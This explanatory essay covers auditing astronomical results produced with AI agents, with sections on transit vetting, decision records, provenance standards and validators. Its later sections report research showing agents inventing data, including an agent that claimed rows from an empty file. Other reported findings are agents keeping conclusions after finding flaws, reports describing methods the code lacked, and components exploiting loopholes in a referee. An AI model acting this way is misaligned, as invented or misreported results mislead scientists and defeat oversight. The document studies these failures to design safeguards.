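# Auditing and independently confirming scientific observations made with AI agents

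## How an observation becomes a scientific claim, and where AI agents take part

An audit traces a scientific result from the published claim back to the raw data and establishes how people and software produced it. Independent confirmation is evidence for the same result from people, code, data or instruments that do not share the original's likely errors. Both practices predate artificial intelligence, but AI agents have made them more pressing. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools such as a code interpreter or a telescope scheduler, and acts on what the tools return. These agents now search telescope archives, write analysis code and report candidate detections.

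Astronomers have adopted AI quickly but with misgivings. Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, cites a 2024 survey of nearly five hundred astronomers, in which 48 percent had used AI to write programs and half were somewhat or very concerned about using it to analyse data. She attributes the concern to invented output and to predictions that nobody can explain. The survey predates the agents of 2026, which do much more than suggest code. These agents take part in many steps of the process that astronomers had already established for turning an observation into a claim, and a single faint dip in a star's light can illustrate the whole process.

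### From pixels to a catalogue entry

When a planet crosses the face of its star, an event called a transit, it blocks a little of the star's light. The fraction blocked is roughly (r/R)², where r is the planet's radius and R the star's (*The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite*, 2024). A planet with a tenth of its star's radius therefore dims the star by 1 percent, and a planet with a hundredth, about the ratio of the Earth to the Sun, dims it by 0.01 percent. NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), launched in 2018, looks for these dips in brightness. *The TESS Objects of Interest Catalog from the TESS Prime Mission* (Guerrero, Seager and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened to the data from the satellite's first two years.

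The first step is calibration, which turns the cameras' digital counts into brightness. A fixed program does this, meaning one whose rules people wrote in advance and which treats every star alike. The program subtracts the detector's fixed pattern, corrects for uneven response, and removes the smear that a camera without a shutter leaves. It then adds up the pixels around the star, about 20 for a bright one and 6 for a faint one, subtracts the background, and removes trends that many stars on the same detector share. The result is a light curve, the star's brightness plotted against time.

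A search program folds the light curve at many trial periods, laying successive stretches on top of one another so that repeated dips add up. One of the two TESS pipelines accepts a signal if it has at least two transits, stands more than 7.1 standard deviations above the noise and passes several consistency tests. The signal is now a candidate, which means it has passed a search but nobody has shown that it is what it appears to be. (The TESS team reserves the name "planet candidate" for signals that survive the next stage.) Crossing the threshold is good evidence that something other than random noise caused the dips, but it cannot show which of the competing explanations is correct. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Mission Data* (2015) states this limit for the same kind of search.

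Vetting uses existing data to check whether a candidate planet could be something else, usually a pair of stars that eclipse each other. *Transit Photometry as an Exoplanet Discovery Method* (2018) explains that when such a pair appears close to a brighter star, the brighter star's light dilutes the deep eclipses until they look like a planet's shallow transit. Signs of this include alternate dips of different depth, a second dip elsewhere in the orbit, and a centre of light that shifts towards a neighbour during the dip. TESS is prone to the problem because one of its pixels can hold several stars. Its pipelines produced 55,281 signals from pre-selected stars and about 105,400 from the full images. Software removed most of them, and groups of at least three people inspected the rest by eye, covering about fifty signals in a two-hour session. The catalogue included 2,241 of them.

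Astronomers then make follow-up observations with other telescopes to test or characterise the candidates. A sharper image can establish which star dims, and a few spectra can show whether the star's velocity varies by tens of kilometres per second, far too much for a planet to cause. By the time of the 2021 catalogue, such work had shown that 565 of the 2,241 candidates, about a quarter, were false positives (something other than planets), even though software and trained people had already passed them all.

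Astronomers traditionally confirm a planet by measuring its mass from that swing in the star's radial velocity. Where the swing is too small to measure, they may instead "validate" the planet statistically, by calculating that every other known explanation is very improbable. The catalogue labels both cases "confirmed planet", so the label does not show whether anyone has measured the planet's mass. False alarms, which are candidates caused by noise or the instrument, have a separate label. When follow-up overturns a candidate, the team leaves its original verdict in place and enters the new one in another column.

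People, fixed programs, classifiers and agents could each do some of this work. A classifier is a trained model that gives each input a score or label and takes no further action. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (2026), which vets signals from the full TESS images, is an example.

| Step | Person | Fixed program | Classifier | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Measures the detector, reviews data quality | Converts counts to brightness by set rules | Flags damaged images | Chooses among data products and corrections, writes code to apply them |
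| Search | Sets the threshold | Folds every light curve in the same way | Scores light curves for transit-like shapes | Chooses the method and period range, changes them after seeing results |
| Vetting | Inspects plots, argues with colleagues | Applies the same tests to every candidate | Labels a candidate planet, binary or noise | Selects tests, writes new ones, drafts a verdict |
| Follow-up observation | Applies for telescope time | Builds a schedule from a priority list | Ranks candidates | Proposes an observation and may operate the telescope |
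| Confirmation | Weighs the rival explanations | Fits an orbit, computes a probability | Supplies one score among the evidence | Chooses which rival models to fit, writes the argument |
| Catalogue entry | Approves the label | Copies the measured values into the table | Suggests a label | Writes the entry or paper, selects what goes into it |

### What an agent adds to older automation

A fixed procedure can already search a large dataset quickly, so speed is not what is new about AI agents. In *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars*, Dallas, Mullally and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed search and a fixed set of vetting measures over 324,530 light curves of 185,422 stars. The run took under 20 minutes and cost less than seven dollars in rented computing. Because the same rules applied to every light curve, the team could count the whole procedure's mistakes by comparing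 its output with results from Kepler, an earlier and more sensitive telescope that had observed the same stars.

In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent searched TESS light curves of about 17,000 stars at a cost of about 58 dollars, roughly ninety times as much per star as the search described above. A program called the referee decided which claims to accept, and it was rewritten four times during the work. Two rewrites closed loopholes that the components proposing the claims had exploited. Another followed when the human operator, vetting by hand, found eclipsing binaries and wrong periods among the accepted signals, and the last fixed a bug. The final referee accepted 47 of 60 known TESS candidates and none of 80 random fakes. These results are respectable, but they describe only the final rules. Only a record of the work can show how many signals the earlier versions accepted or rejected,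 and what anybody changed in response.

Most agent systems write new code for each task and do not add it to a reviewed library, according to *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026). A scientist therefore has the added work of checking new code for each result, whereas one careful review of a fixed program covers every star.

An agent may also decide what to observe or what to report. StarWhisper, one of the systems surveyed in *MAASAI* (2026), connects a language model to software for planning observations, controlling telescopes and processing the data. *A sub-Earth-sized TESS planet candidate in the nearby M-dwarf binary GJ 774* (2026) began as a test of whether an agent can search for, vet and write up a planet with minimal human input. Its author is a software engineer with no training in astronomy. The TESS team trains its vetters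 extensively before they join a group session. This work began without that human expertise, so checking the candidate depends more on the light curves, scripts and outputs that the author made public.

### Three questions about one result

In 2016 Crossfield and colleagues validated K2-67 as a planet on a 24-day orbit, using data from K2, the Kepler telescope's second mission. They had not measured its mass, but had calculated a probability of about one in a thousand that it was a false positive. Astronomers typically set the threshold for validation at 1 percent or 0.1 percent. A year later, *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* (Shporer, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reported that K2-67's supposed planet was a low-mass star.

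An audit checks whether the first team produced its result in the way it stated. Shporer and colleagues did not set out to conduct one, but they obtained part of the original calculations from Crossfield and went through them. They describe no departure from the published procedure, but they do describe a weak input. The model of the host star fitted its data badly, which made the estimated sizes of both the star and its companion about 20 percent too small.

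Reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data. Shporer and colleagues processed the K2 data themselves and mostly found transits like those Crossfield's team had reported. They do not report rerunning the probability calculation, so they reproduced the transits but not the probabilities assigned to them.

Checking whether K2-67 was a planet required evidence that the light curve did not contain. Seven spectra from the Keck telescope in Hawaii showed the host star moving back and forth with an amplitude of 12 kilometres per second. A companion of Jupiter's mass on the same orbit would have caused less than a tenth of a kilometre per second. The companion has 16 percent of the Sun's mass, so it is a small star, not a planet.

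A sharp auditor might have caught this, since the poor fit was visible in the diagnostic plots, but would have learned only that the probability was unreliable, not that the companion is a star. For K2-76, another validated planet that the same team overturned, a better model of the star would hardly have helped. The companion's radius is 0.89 times Jupiter's, which is normal for a planet, but its mass is about 99 times Jupiter's. Because large planets and the smallest stars overlap in size, telling which it was required measuring its mass.

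Not all writers use these terms the same way. Offner calls a result reproducible when independent observers can consistently verify it, which combines reproduction with independent confirmation. For work with agents, it is useful to separate the two, because reproduction can mean either rerunning code that an agent saved or giving the agent the same task again. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) warns that language models' output varies between runs, depends on the wording of the prompt and changes across versions. In one test in *ASTRA* (2026), identical runs of code-executing agents split evenly on the final physical conclusion. In another, the experimenters planted a wrong reference value, and every run adopted it. Whether fresh runs agree is therefore not a reliable test of whether a result is sound.

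Even a successful reproduction needs close reading. Zhou's agents reanalysed archived X-ray observations of the black hole system Cygnus X-1 and compared 14 quantities with the published values. All agreed within three standard deviations, but the ten that concerned the strength of the polarization were all lower than published, which does not look like random scatter. Another team had traced the offset to the way the analysis weights individual X-ray detections. Because the original analysis and the reanalysis start from the same photons in the same telescope, their agreement could not rule out a fault in the telescope.

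### Where errors come from

Five sources of error matter for everything that follows.

- The instrument: TESS regularly slows the spinning wheels that steer it, which disturbs its pointing and can leave a dip in the light curve.
- Another natural source: two stars eclipse each other and pass for a planet.
- Defective code: a reviewing agent in the *Infinity Machine* search caught a reference date that was wrong by 1,000 days.
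- An invented value: an agent under pressure to finish reports a number that no analysis produced.
- Unreported searching: a one-in-a-thousand coincidence looks impressive until one learns that it took a thousand attempts to find.

Good records give an audit a fair chance of finding defective code, invented values and unreported searching, because these leave traces in files. A spacecraft disturbance or an eclipsing binary can go undetected even when the code is correct and the log is accurate. Reproducing the analysis catches some coding errors but leaves any problems with the data in place. A candidate can therefore pass every check inside one laboratory and still need confirmation from another group's telescope.

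### Why observation differs from experiment

A chemist who doubts a result can repeat the reaction, leave out an ingredient and see what changes. *ASTRA* contrasts astronomy with chemistry, where a machine can check whether an agent running the lab hardware has succeeded. Offner points out that astronomers cannot travel outside the solar system to collect samples or recreate the extreme conditions of space on Earth. They infer mass, temperature and density from light, and they cannot switch off a background star to see whether a dip in the measured light disappears.

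Transits are relatively easy to confirm because they repeat. The one signal that survived the *Infinity Machine* search had a period fitted to two stretches of TESS data, and that period correctly predicted dips in two later stretches that were not used to select the signal. Noise would do as well with a probability of about 0.002. This result made noise an unlikely explanation but did not rule out an eclipsing binary or a faint neighbour, so the write-up calls the signal "a candidate, not a planet". Further confirmation requires other instruments, which are scarce. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, notes that confirmation by spectroscopy uses telescope time that brightness measurements do not, and that follow-up from space costs orders of magnitude more per target.

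A particular supernova or earthquake cannot be repeated. Other instruments may have recorded it, or may still record its aftermath, but nobody can go back and record what was missed. If an agent chose where to point the telescope that night, its choice also determined what evidence exists for anyone to check.

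## What to record about an agent's decisions

To find out why an agent chose one target over another, an auditor relies on what the software recorded at the time. Each choice should have a decision record, which contains its inputs, model version, output and consequence. Decision records are part of a result's provenance, the wider record of the data, software, people and agents that produced it.

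An ordinary log of what ran is not enough to audit an agent's decisions. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that knowing task B followed task A does not explain why the software ran B instead of C. In a fixed program, anyone can find the reason in the code, but an agent's choice depends on the prompt (the text that the model receives), the version of the model, and often chance. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant that keeps its own log, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for recording such choices.

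### The fields of a decision record

The table combines Alnasir's list of what to keep when a model makes a decision with the contents of the *K-Dense BYOK* log, and adds entries needed to audit a search. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so changing a single pixel in an image changes its hash. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words.

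| Field | What to store | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | File identifiers and a hash of each file | Did the agent work on the data that the paper names? |
| Prompt and response | The full text sent to the model and its raw reply | What information did the model have, and did the software read its answer correctly? |
| Model | Name, exact version, provider | Which model made the choice, and can anyone still run it? |
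| Settings | Temperature, random seed, other parameters | How much could chance have changed the answer? |
| Tool calls | Each tool's inputs, outputs and time | Did a program produce this number? |
| Code | The version of every script, including the agent's own, and the software environment | Can someone else run the same calculation? |
| Thresholds | The cut-off or rule, with the date of any change | Did the bar move after the results came in? |
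| Rejected options and candidates | What the agent passed over, with scores and stated reasons | What might another choice have found? |
| Human interventions | Who approved, corrected or overruled the agent, and when | Whose judgement does the result rest on? |
| Action and result | The command, whether it ran, what came back | Did the decision take effect as written? |

Rejections are easy to leave out of the record because a paper is about the candidates that survived. Alnasir gives an example from drug discovery, where a model discards most of a vast set of molecules before computationally intensive calculations begin. The record has to include the model and the threshold that eliminated each candidate, since both affect how to interpret the final shortlist. Similarly, if an agent in a planet search drops a star on the first pass, no human vetter sees it, and only the log shows that the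 star was in the search. The same entries provide the count of searches tried, which is necessary for any later estimate of significance.

The reasons for decisions also go missing. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook used by humans* (2026) includes an audit of seven months of records in a notebook that people and language-model agents shared. When several curves fit the same measurements, someone has to choose which one to accept. The reason for that choice was recorded only in the free text of one agent study, because the notebook had no field for it.

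Human interventions need their own field because it can easily become unclear who was responsible for a decision. In the X-ray experiments of *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one scientist gave high-level guidance while several agents measured, analysed and decided what to do next. The team kept every exchange between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. The paper argues that existing provenance systems mostly record what ran and are less explicit about the reasoning and responsibility behind a decision. In the *Infinity Machine* search, a log covering only the agents would have left out the operator's vetting, which prompted one of the changes to the referee.

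A log of an agent's tool calls can miss files that its scripts read. The *K-Dense BYOK* assistant writes one line for every action, with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model in effect, and a fingerprint of each file that the action read or wrote. This works well when a tool names the file it opens. When the agent runs a script, the recorder does not capture what happens inside it and has to compare the working folder before and after. That comparison reveals the files that the script changed but not, by itself, the ones it only read. Most scientific outputs come from scripts, so the log is least complete for the work an auditor most needs to check.

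### A solar telescope that logs its choices

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that can run a solar telescope at Ganyu, on the Chinese coast. The telescope observes the Sun's whole disk in four spectral lines and monitors space weather. Its older control program distinguished only between clear and cloudy skies and could not switch automatically when a flare began.

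Three agents monitor the conditions. One checks images for wind shake and stripes caused by cloud, one checks an all-sky camera, and one looks for active regions, the magnetically disturbed patches where flares occur. Each sends advice with a confidence score to a central language model, which decides how to observe. If cloud is approaching while an active region looks likely to flare, the central model may choose the rapid flare mode, which uses a two-second cadence and five exposure lengths, and add an instruction to pause when the cloud arrives.

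For every decision, the system logs five things:

- the agents' data and confidence scores;
- the complete prompt to the central model and its raw response;
- the observing command that the software extracted from the response;
- the verdict of a validation step, with the reason for any rejection;
- confirmation that the command ran, or an error.

An auditor can use these entries to locate a mistake. For example, the telescope might have started the flare mode under thick cloud. If the cloud agent reported a clear sky, it misread the camera image. If it reported cloud and the central model still chose to start, the error was in the central model's decision. If the model's response was to wait but the extracted command was to start, the software misread the response.

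The older control program validates each command by checking it against physical limits, and sends back any command that breaks them. Further limits in the software, electronics and mechanics serve as backup. These checks protect the telescope from invented or garbled commands, but they do not test whether an observation is worth making. The log would record an unnecessary switch to flare mode as "accepted", because the term means only that a command is safe to carry out.

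The five entries do not include the model's version, its settings or the version of the code. An auditor can work out some of this from the system's logs, which record the time of every switch between the remote model and its fallback modes. The agents' memory is harder to reconstruct because it keeps changing. When the central model rejects an agent's advice, the software multiplies the weight of the related memory by 0.85, so three rejections in a row cut it by nearly 40 percent. Each night a language model also condenses the day's events into three to five insights. An agent could therefore give different advice in May and in July under the same sky, and to find out why, an auditor would need a copy of its memory from each date.

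Tong and colleagues ran most of their tests by replaying archived data. The cloud analysis found every episode of cloud on ten dates and raised no false alarms. The wind check flagged 29 of 176 magnetic images, in agreement with manual inspection. The search for active regions found 102, compared with 100 on the official American list, but lists with similar totals can contain different regions. The team measured position offsets for only 12 matched pairs, on the four dates when the counts agreed exactly, and the average was about 8 percent of the Sun's radius. The software also translated every test command correctly.

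These tests all cover the parts that inform a decision or carry it out. The paper reports no test of whether the central model chose well, or of whether an outsider could reconstruct a decision from the log. Its statement that every decision is "fully auditable" therefore describes the design rather than a test result.

### Turning the log into a graph

A chronological log is hard to audit, even when it is complete, because an auditor wants to start from a suspicious value and trace it back through the steps that produced it. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds agents' logs as dependency diagrams, notes that related steps may be far apart in the original log and that the role of an intermediate number is hard to see in a tool's output.

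The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has published a vocabulary for doing this. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) uses three main classes:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a number or a printed page.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as a calibration.
- An agent is something that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

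"Agent" here covers a person, an institution or any running program, not just an AI agent. Named links join the classes: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. One agent can also act on behalf of another, and the agent that delegated the work keeps some of the responsibility.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to language models. It treats an AI agent as a special kind of agent, each tool execution and model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. A model call links to its prompt, its response, and a description of the model with its name, provider and temperature. A tool execution links to the model calls that informed it. The software captures all this while the tools run, using a line of code above each tool's function and a wrapper around the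 model.

An invented candidate shows how the graph works. An agent reports a planet 1.1 times as wide as the Earth. Star B appears close to the target, star A, in the sky but is too faint to affect the measured dip in brightness.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue search | Position of the target | Two rows: star A, 1.0 solar radii; star B, 0.5 solar radii | AI agent |
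| Model call | Prompt containing the target's name and both rows | Response choosing star B | AI agent |
| Tool that sets the star's radius | Response | Stellar radius: 0.5 solar radii | AI agent |
| Transit fit | Light curve | Depth of the dip: 0.04 percent | Fixed program |
| Radius calculation | Depth, stellar radius | Planet radius: 1.1 Earth radii | AI agent |
| Target ranking | Planet radius | High priority for follow-up | Fixed program |

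A reviewer doubts the planet's radius and works backwards. The calculation used a transit depth of 0.0004, whose square root is 0.02, so the planet is 2 percent as wide as its star. It used a stellar radius half the Sun's, and the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so the planet is 0.02 × 0.5 × 109, or about 1.1, times as wide as the Earth. The reviewer finds no errors in the arithmetic, the transit fit or the light curve. The reviewer then traces the stellar radius to the model's response, which selected star B, and to the prompt, which named star A as the target and listed both stars' rows correctly. The error was therefore the model's selection of star B. With star A's radius, the planet is 2.2 times as wide as the Earth.

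The reviewer can also work forwards from the wrong stellar radius to find which results depended on it. Someone has to redo the planet's radius and the ranking, which both used it, but the transit fit didn't use it and doesn't need to be redone.

If the team had kept only data and code, the reviewer would have found a working script and a stellar radius that appears in a real catalogue. Even a rule requiring a documented source for every number would have allowed that radius.

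Souza and colleagues describe five queries of this kind, including which prompt preceded a surprising decision and which later steps an error affected. They demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, because the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The printer builds a part layer by layer, and researchers are studying whether an agent can use a language model to choose the control settings for each layer. Each choice affects the next, so a bad one can affect the rest of the part. Souza and colleagues showed that the graph can answer such queries, but they did not measure how often a person using it finds an error that nobody planted or already knew about. The first version also stored only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the scheme has room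 for more.

A graph can also suggest more influence than there was. In a W3C example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint, even though the painter used it in the same session. Similarly, an agent's prompt may contain ten files when the response depends on only one. The graph then narrows the search to those ten files, but somebody still has to find out which one affected the response.

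### The astronomers' own standard

Astronomers already have a standard for recording provenance, the Provenance Data Model. The International Virtual Observatory Alliance (IVOA), which sets the rules that let archives exchange data, approved it in April 2020, according to *Provenance of astronomical data* (Servillat, 2022). The working group had reworked the model after a round of comments in November 2018 ended without consensus, according to IVOA's *Provenance Data Model RFC #2 Page*.

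The standard builds on W3C's three classes and adds details that astronomers need, such as a processing step's parameters and the role each file played in it. For example, subtracting a dark frame from an image takes two images as input, and the record has to show which one is the dark frame. The October 2019 draft, *IVOA Provenance Data Model* (Servillat, Riebe and colleagues, 2019), lists questions that the model should help to answer, such as whether an image came from the old pipeline with a known bug for bright objects, and which files used the faulty file X and need reprocessing.

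The draft covers AI agents only in part. It allows an agent to be a person, an organisation or a software agent, and an AI agent fits the last type. Its example of a software agent is "a cron job or a trigger", meaning a program that starts at a set time or in response to an event. But the draft has no class for a prompt, a response or a model call. A project could store a prompt as an entity and a model call as an activity, because those classes are very general, but two observatories might do this in incompatible ways. The draft also has no counterpart to W3C's link for delegation, so it offers no standard way to record that an agent pointed a telescope on behalf of a particular astronomer. PROV-AGENT extends the same W3C core, so combining it with the draft looks feasible.

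Two of Servillat's practical recommendations suit agents well. The first is to record each event when it occurs and link it to earlier events, without regard to what should come next. An agent may plan five vetting tests and run only three, so a record built from the plan would be wrong. The second is to put a short record of the last step in the header of any file that will be shared, because the full history back to the raw data is too large to put inside an image. The header lists the software and its version, a contact, and the identifiers of the inputs, so anyone can rebuild the chain one file at a time. If an agent produced the file, the header could also include the identifier of the decision record.

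### Linking each claim to its evidence

Readers of a paper start from a sentence, not a file. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that every key claim in an agent's report should link to the specific evidence for it, and that checking a claim should take far less effort than producing it. They propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can follow all the way back to a source.
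- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source actually supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes that an expert needs to check a claim.

In the worked example, a report makes three claims with four citations. One claim has a complete path to its source, so coverage is 0.33. One citation supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The report discloses none of the contradictions among its sources, so transparency is zero. Coverage alone would be a poor guide, since an agent can attach a real source to every sentence even when none of the sources support the sentences they're attached to.

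An action log alone can leave a false claim hard to trace. The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, had to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time, yet the manuscript claimed improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but outside evaluators still needed hours to work out how the claim had come about. A link from the word "efficiency" to the measured computing time would have exposed the problem quickly. In astronomy, the equivalent would be to link a statement that a candidate passed every vetting test to the output of each test.

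Software can do some of this checking. Rasheed and colleagues propose using automatic scores to assess whether a source supports a claim, though those scores can also be wrong. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives separate audit agents access to a project's checkpoints, memory files and version history. In read-only mode, these agents can trace a finding but cannot alter anything, and they must base their answers on existing files.

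### What a record cannot do

Many agents run on models that a company hosts. Stevance, an Oxford astrophysicist who builds recommendation systems for sky surveys, asks in *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it* what happens if the company withdraws the version a scientist relied on and the new one behaves differently. Stevance adds that the company may also raise the price beyond what a grant can pay, or go out of business. The record would then give the model's exact name, but nobody could run it.

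Rerunning an agent can give different results even while its model is still available. Alnasir accepts that exact replay of an agent's work may be impossible, or even scientifically undesirable, and distinguishes four aims of differing strength: repeating every step exactly, reaching the same decisions, reaching statistically equivalent results, and reconstructing the evidence that justified each decision. He wants authors to state which one they mean. When an agent has steered a telescope, reconstructing the evidence is often the most that auditors can do.

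A model's stated reason for a choice may not be what determined it. In the invented example, the model might write that star B lies closer to the target's position. The record proves that the model wrote this, but not that distance determined the choice. The model might have tended to pick whichever row came last and written an equally sensible explanation. Rasheed and colleagues argue more generally that an agent interprets its results inside the model's calculations, which cannot be recovered from a log of actions. They propose a graph that stores reasoning steps, but it has the same problem if the model writes those steps.

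An auditor can at least test a stated reason. Swapping the two rows in the prompt and repeating the call many times would show whether the choice depends on the distance or on the order of the rows. The test requires the original model, so it becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that model.

The simplest protection is to archive the outputs and the code, then rerun the code with the stored outputs in place of the model. In the invented example, this would give 1.1 Earth radii again, and replacing star B with star A would give 2.2. This is usually enough for a question about one published number, and it would still be possible in ten years if the data, scripts and software environment survive.

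It is not enough for estimating how often the agent makes such mistakes. If the same agent chose catalogue rows for ten thousand stars, an auditor would want to test it on new cases. The team can make this possible by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and archiving the parameters with a hash. The drawback is that closed models often perform better, as Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge. For the solar telescope, Tong and colleagues planned to run a local model on the station's own hardware, but had not yet compared its performance with that of the remote model. Even with archived parameters, results can vary with the hardware.

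Stevance argues that a model is not reproducible without its training data, because other people must be able to repeat and understand the training as well as the output. This seems more than necessary for auditing a single decision, but the training data would help auditors check whether it already included the published properties of a star that the model was reported to have measured. She also advises using the simplest tool that works. If a fixed rule can match a target to its catalogue row, the team has no model call to preserve for that step.

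### What to keep, and who may change it

It is sensible to store whatever a project cannot regenerate. Servillat notes that with detailed provenance a project need not store every intermediate file, since it can regenerate many of them easily. This applies to a calibrated image made by a fixed program, but not to a model's response, which may never recur. Prompts, responses, thresholds, rejected candidates, human interventions, code and the hashes of raw data therefore belong in the permanent archive. A project can delete intermediate images once it has confirmed that the archived code reproduces them. It can keep only summaries of processor loads and routine status checks.

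Deleting too much can prevent others from rerunning a computation. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) notes that readers can inspect its research packages if the links between the parts are intact, but that to rerun the computation they also need the retained inputs and the conditions under which the software ran.

Summaries of the decisions themselves are riskier. The nightly digests in the solar telescope's memory may help its agents improve, but a language model writes them, and a list of three to five insights could easily omit a rejected observation that an auditor needs. The full log therefore has to be kept as well.

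Recording an agent's decisions as text takes little space. Ten thousand decisions with 100 kilobytes of text each fill one gigabyte, while a single 2048 by 2048 pixel solar image takes about 8 megabytes at two bytes per pixel, as much as about eighty decisions. Storing each image once and referring to it by its hash saves most of the space. Critics object more to the labour and computing needed to maintain a full provenance graph. Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking by hand can take more effort than producing the work, and cite studies in which graphs made agents cheaper or more capable. Those studies mostly concern graphs used as an agent's working memory, so they are weak evidence about how much labour and computing an audit trail needs.

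Confidentiality limits who may read the log. Prompts can contain unpublished positions, a partner's private data or a colleague's blunt opinion of a candidate. Alnasir warns that policies covering only raw data and final results miss the intermediate material, which may retain restricted information. If sensitive entries were deleted, an auditor could not tell them from events that were never recorded. *AIPOCH Open-Science* cites a proposal that avoids this by hiding an event's content but preserving its identity, so the log would still show that a model call took place. If the log also kept a hash of the hidden text, a referee who later received that text in confidence could check that it was the original.

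Nobody, including the agent, should be able to alter an entry. The *K-Dense BYOK* assistant only adds lines to its log and uses hashes to link each line to the one before, so changing an old line breaks the chain. Corrections go in as new entries, as they do in the TESS catalogue. However, anyone who controls the whole file can change a line and recompute every hash after it. This is a practical concern because the assistant keeps its log in the project folder, where the agent also runs commands. Regularly depositing the latest hash with an archive or journal would reveal such a rewrite. Servillat and colleagues similarly suggest that, for observatories in general, an authority endorse the provenance or the provenance have its own documented history.

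## Checking the code and the numbers an agent reports

An unaltered log can accurately record a wrong result, so someone still has to check that the code does what the paper describes and that each number comes from the data. Several teams have measured how often agents' work fails these checks.

### How often agents get it wrong

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven language models tasks that no agent could complete honestly, because the data were missing or far too sparse. One file of machine sensor readings had nine column headings and no rows of data. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C, and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

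In tests by Yang and colleagues, the instructions forbade the agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. The agents invented data in 36 of 63 runs (57.1 percent) and did not disclose it in 13 (20.6 percent of all runs). When the researchers removed those instructions, the agents still invented data in 35 runs (55.6 percent), but failed to disclose it in only 2 (3.2 percent). An auditor should therefore check the prompt for any instruction that rules out failure, and look for synthetic data even if the prompt contains no such instruction.

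The 63 runs provide less evidence than 63 independent runs would, because they come from 21 pairings of a model with a task, each run three times, and nearly every pairing led to the same decision about inventing data in all three runs. Yang and colleagues also labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well the annotators agreed.

An agent may also notice a problem and report the result anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks drawn mostly from recent papers. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5 percent), the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and left the conclusion unchanged. One agent found that its baseline was broken, did not make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline.

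In 72.1 percent of runs, the report described a method that the code did not implement. The code and the report were usually in the same folder, so comparing them would have exposed the mismatch. Stronger models may not solve this problem. Rates of invented results ranged from 3 in 100 runs for the best systems to 36 in 100 for the worst, but unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems.

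Another AI agent did most of this scoring. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85 percent of the failures it flagged matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81 percent of the failures they had marked. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of failures that includes the uncorrected flaws, because those labels depend more on judgement. The 82.5 percent figure could be off by a fair amount, but the behaviour is clearly common.

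An agent's report can cite a source for every claim and still contain false claims. Kosmos, a commercial research agent, cites a paper or an analysis notebook for each statement in its reports. For a test described in Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), *Kosmos*, its developers picked three reports as representative. Expert scientists checked 102 statements from these reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and found 79.4 percent of them accurate. The share was 85.5 percent for statements about data analysis and 82.1 percent for statements about the literature, but only 57.9 percent for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. That last figure corresponds to 11 of 19 statements, so it is imprecise. Evaluators may also have rejected some statements because they would have chosen a different method.

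Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work that the check was meant to verify.

### Which numbers may enter a report

Zhou's X-ray pipeline, introduced earlier for its reanalysis of the black hole system Cygnus X-1, has safeguards against these failures. It analyses data from the Imaging X-ray Polarimetry Explorer (IXPE), a satellite that measures the polarization of X-rays. The polarization degree is the share of the light that vibrates in a preferred direction, and the polarization angle gives that direction. Many agent systems rely on prompts or debate to make agents reason more carefully. Zhou's pipeline uses both, but it also checks what the agents produce when an agent reports a number and when a new analysis tool is added to the toolkit.

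An agent can finish its task only by submitting a report to a fixed program called the validator. The validator accepts a number only if one of these conditions holds:

- the number appears in the recorded output of a toolkit tool that the report cites;
- the number appears in the scientist's request;
- the report gives the number's location in a published paper.

A number from a web page, a file the agent happened to read or a command typed into the shell does not count. Neither does output from a failed run or a run on synthetic data, or anything computed from such output. The validator also compares each cited output with its hash and returns rejected reports to the agent with the reasons. The prompts state that agents may report failure without penalty. Zhou bases this choice on the results of Yang and colleagues.

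In one run, the toolkit had no working tool for a particular spectral fit, so an agent did the fit in a shell session and obtained a polarization degree and angle. It passed both values to the agent in charge of the analysis, which left them out because the fit had not subtracted the background. The final report listed the two quantities as not measured. The validator would have rejected the values anyway, because it does not accept shell output as support for a reported number.

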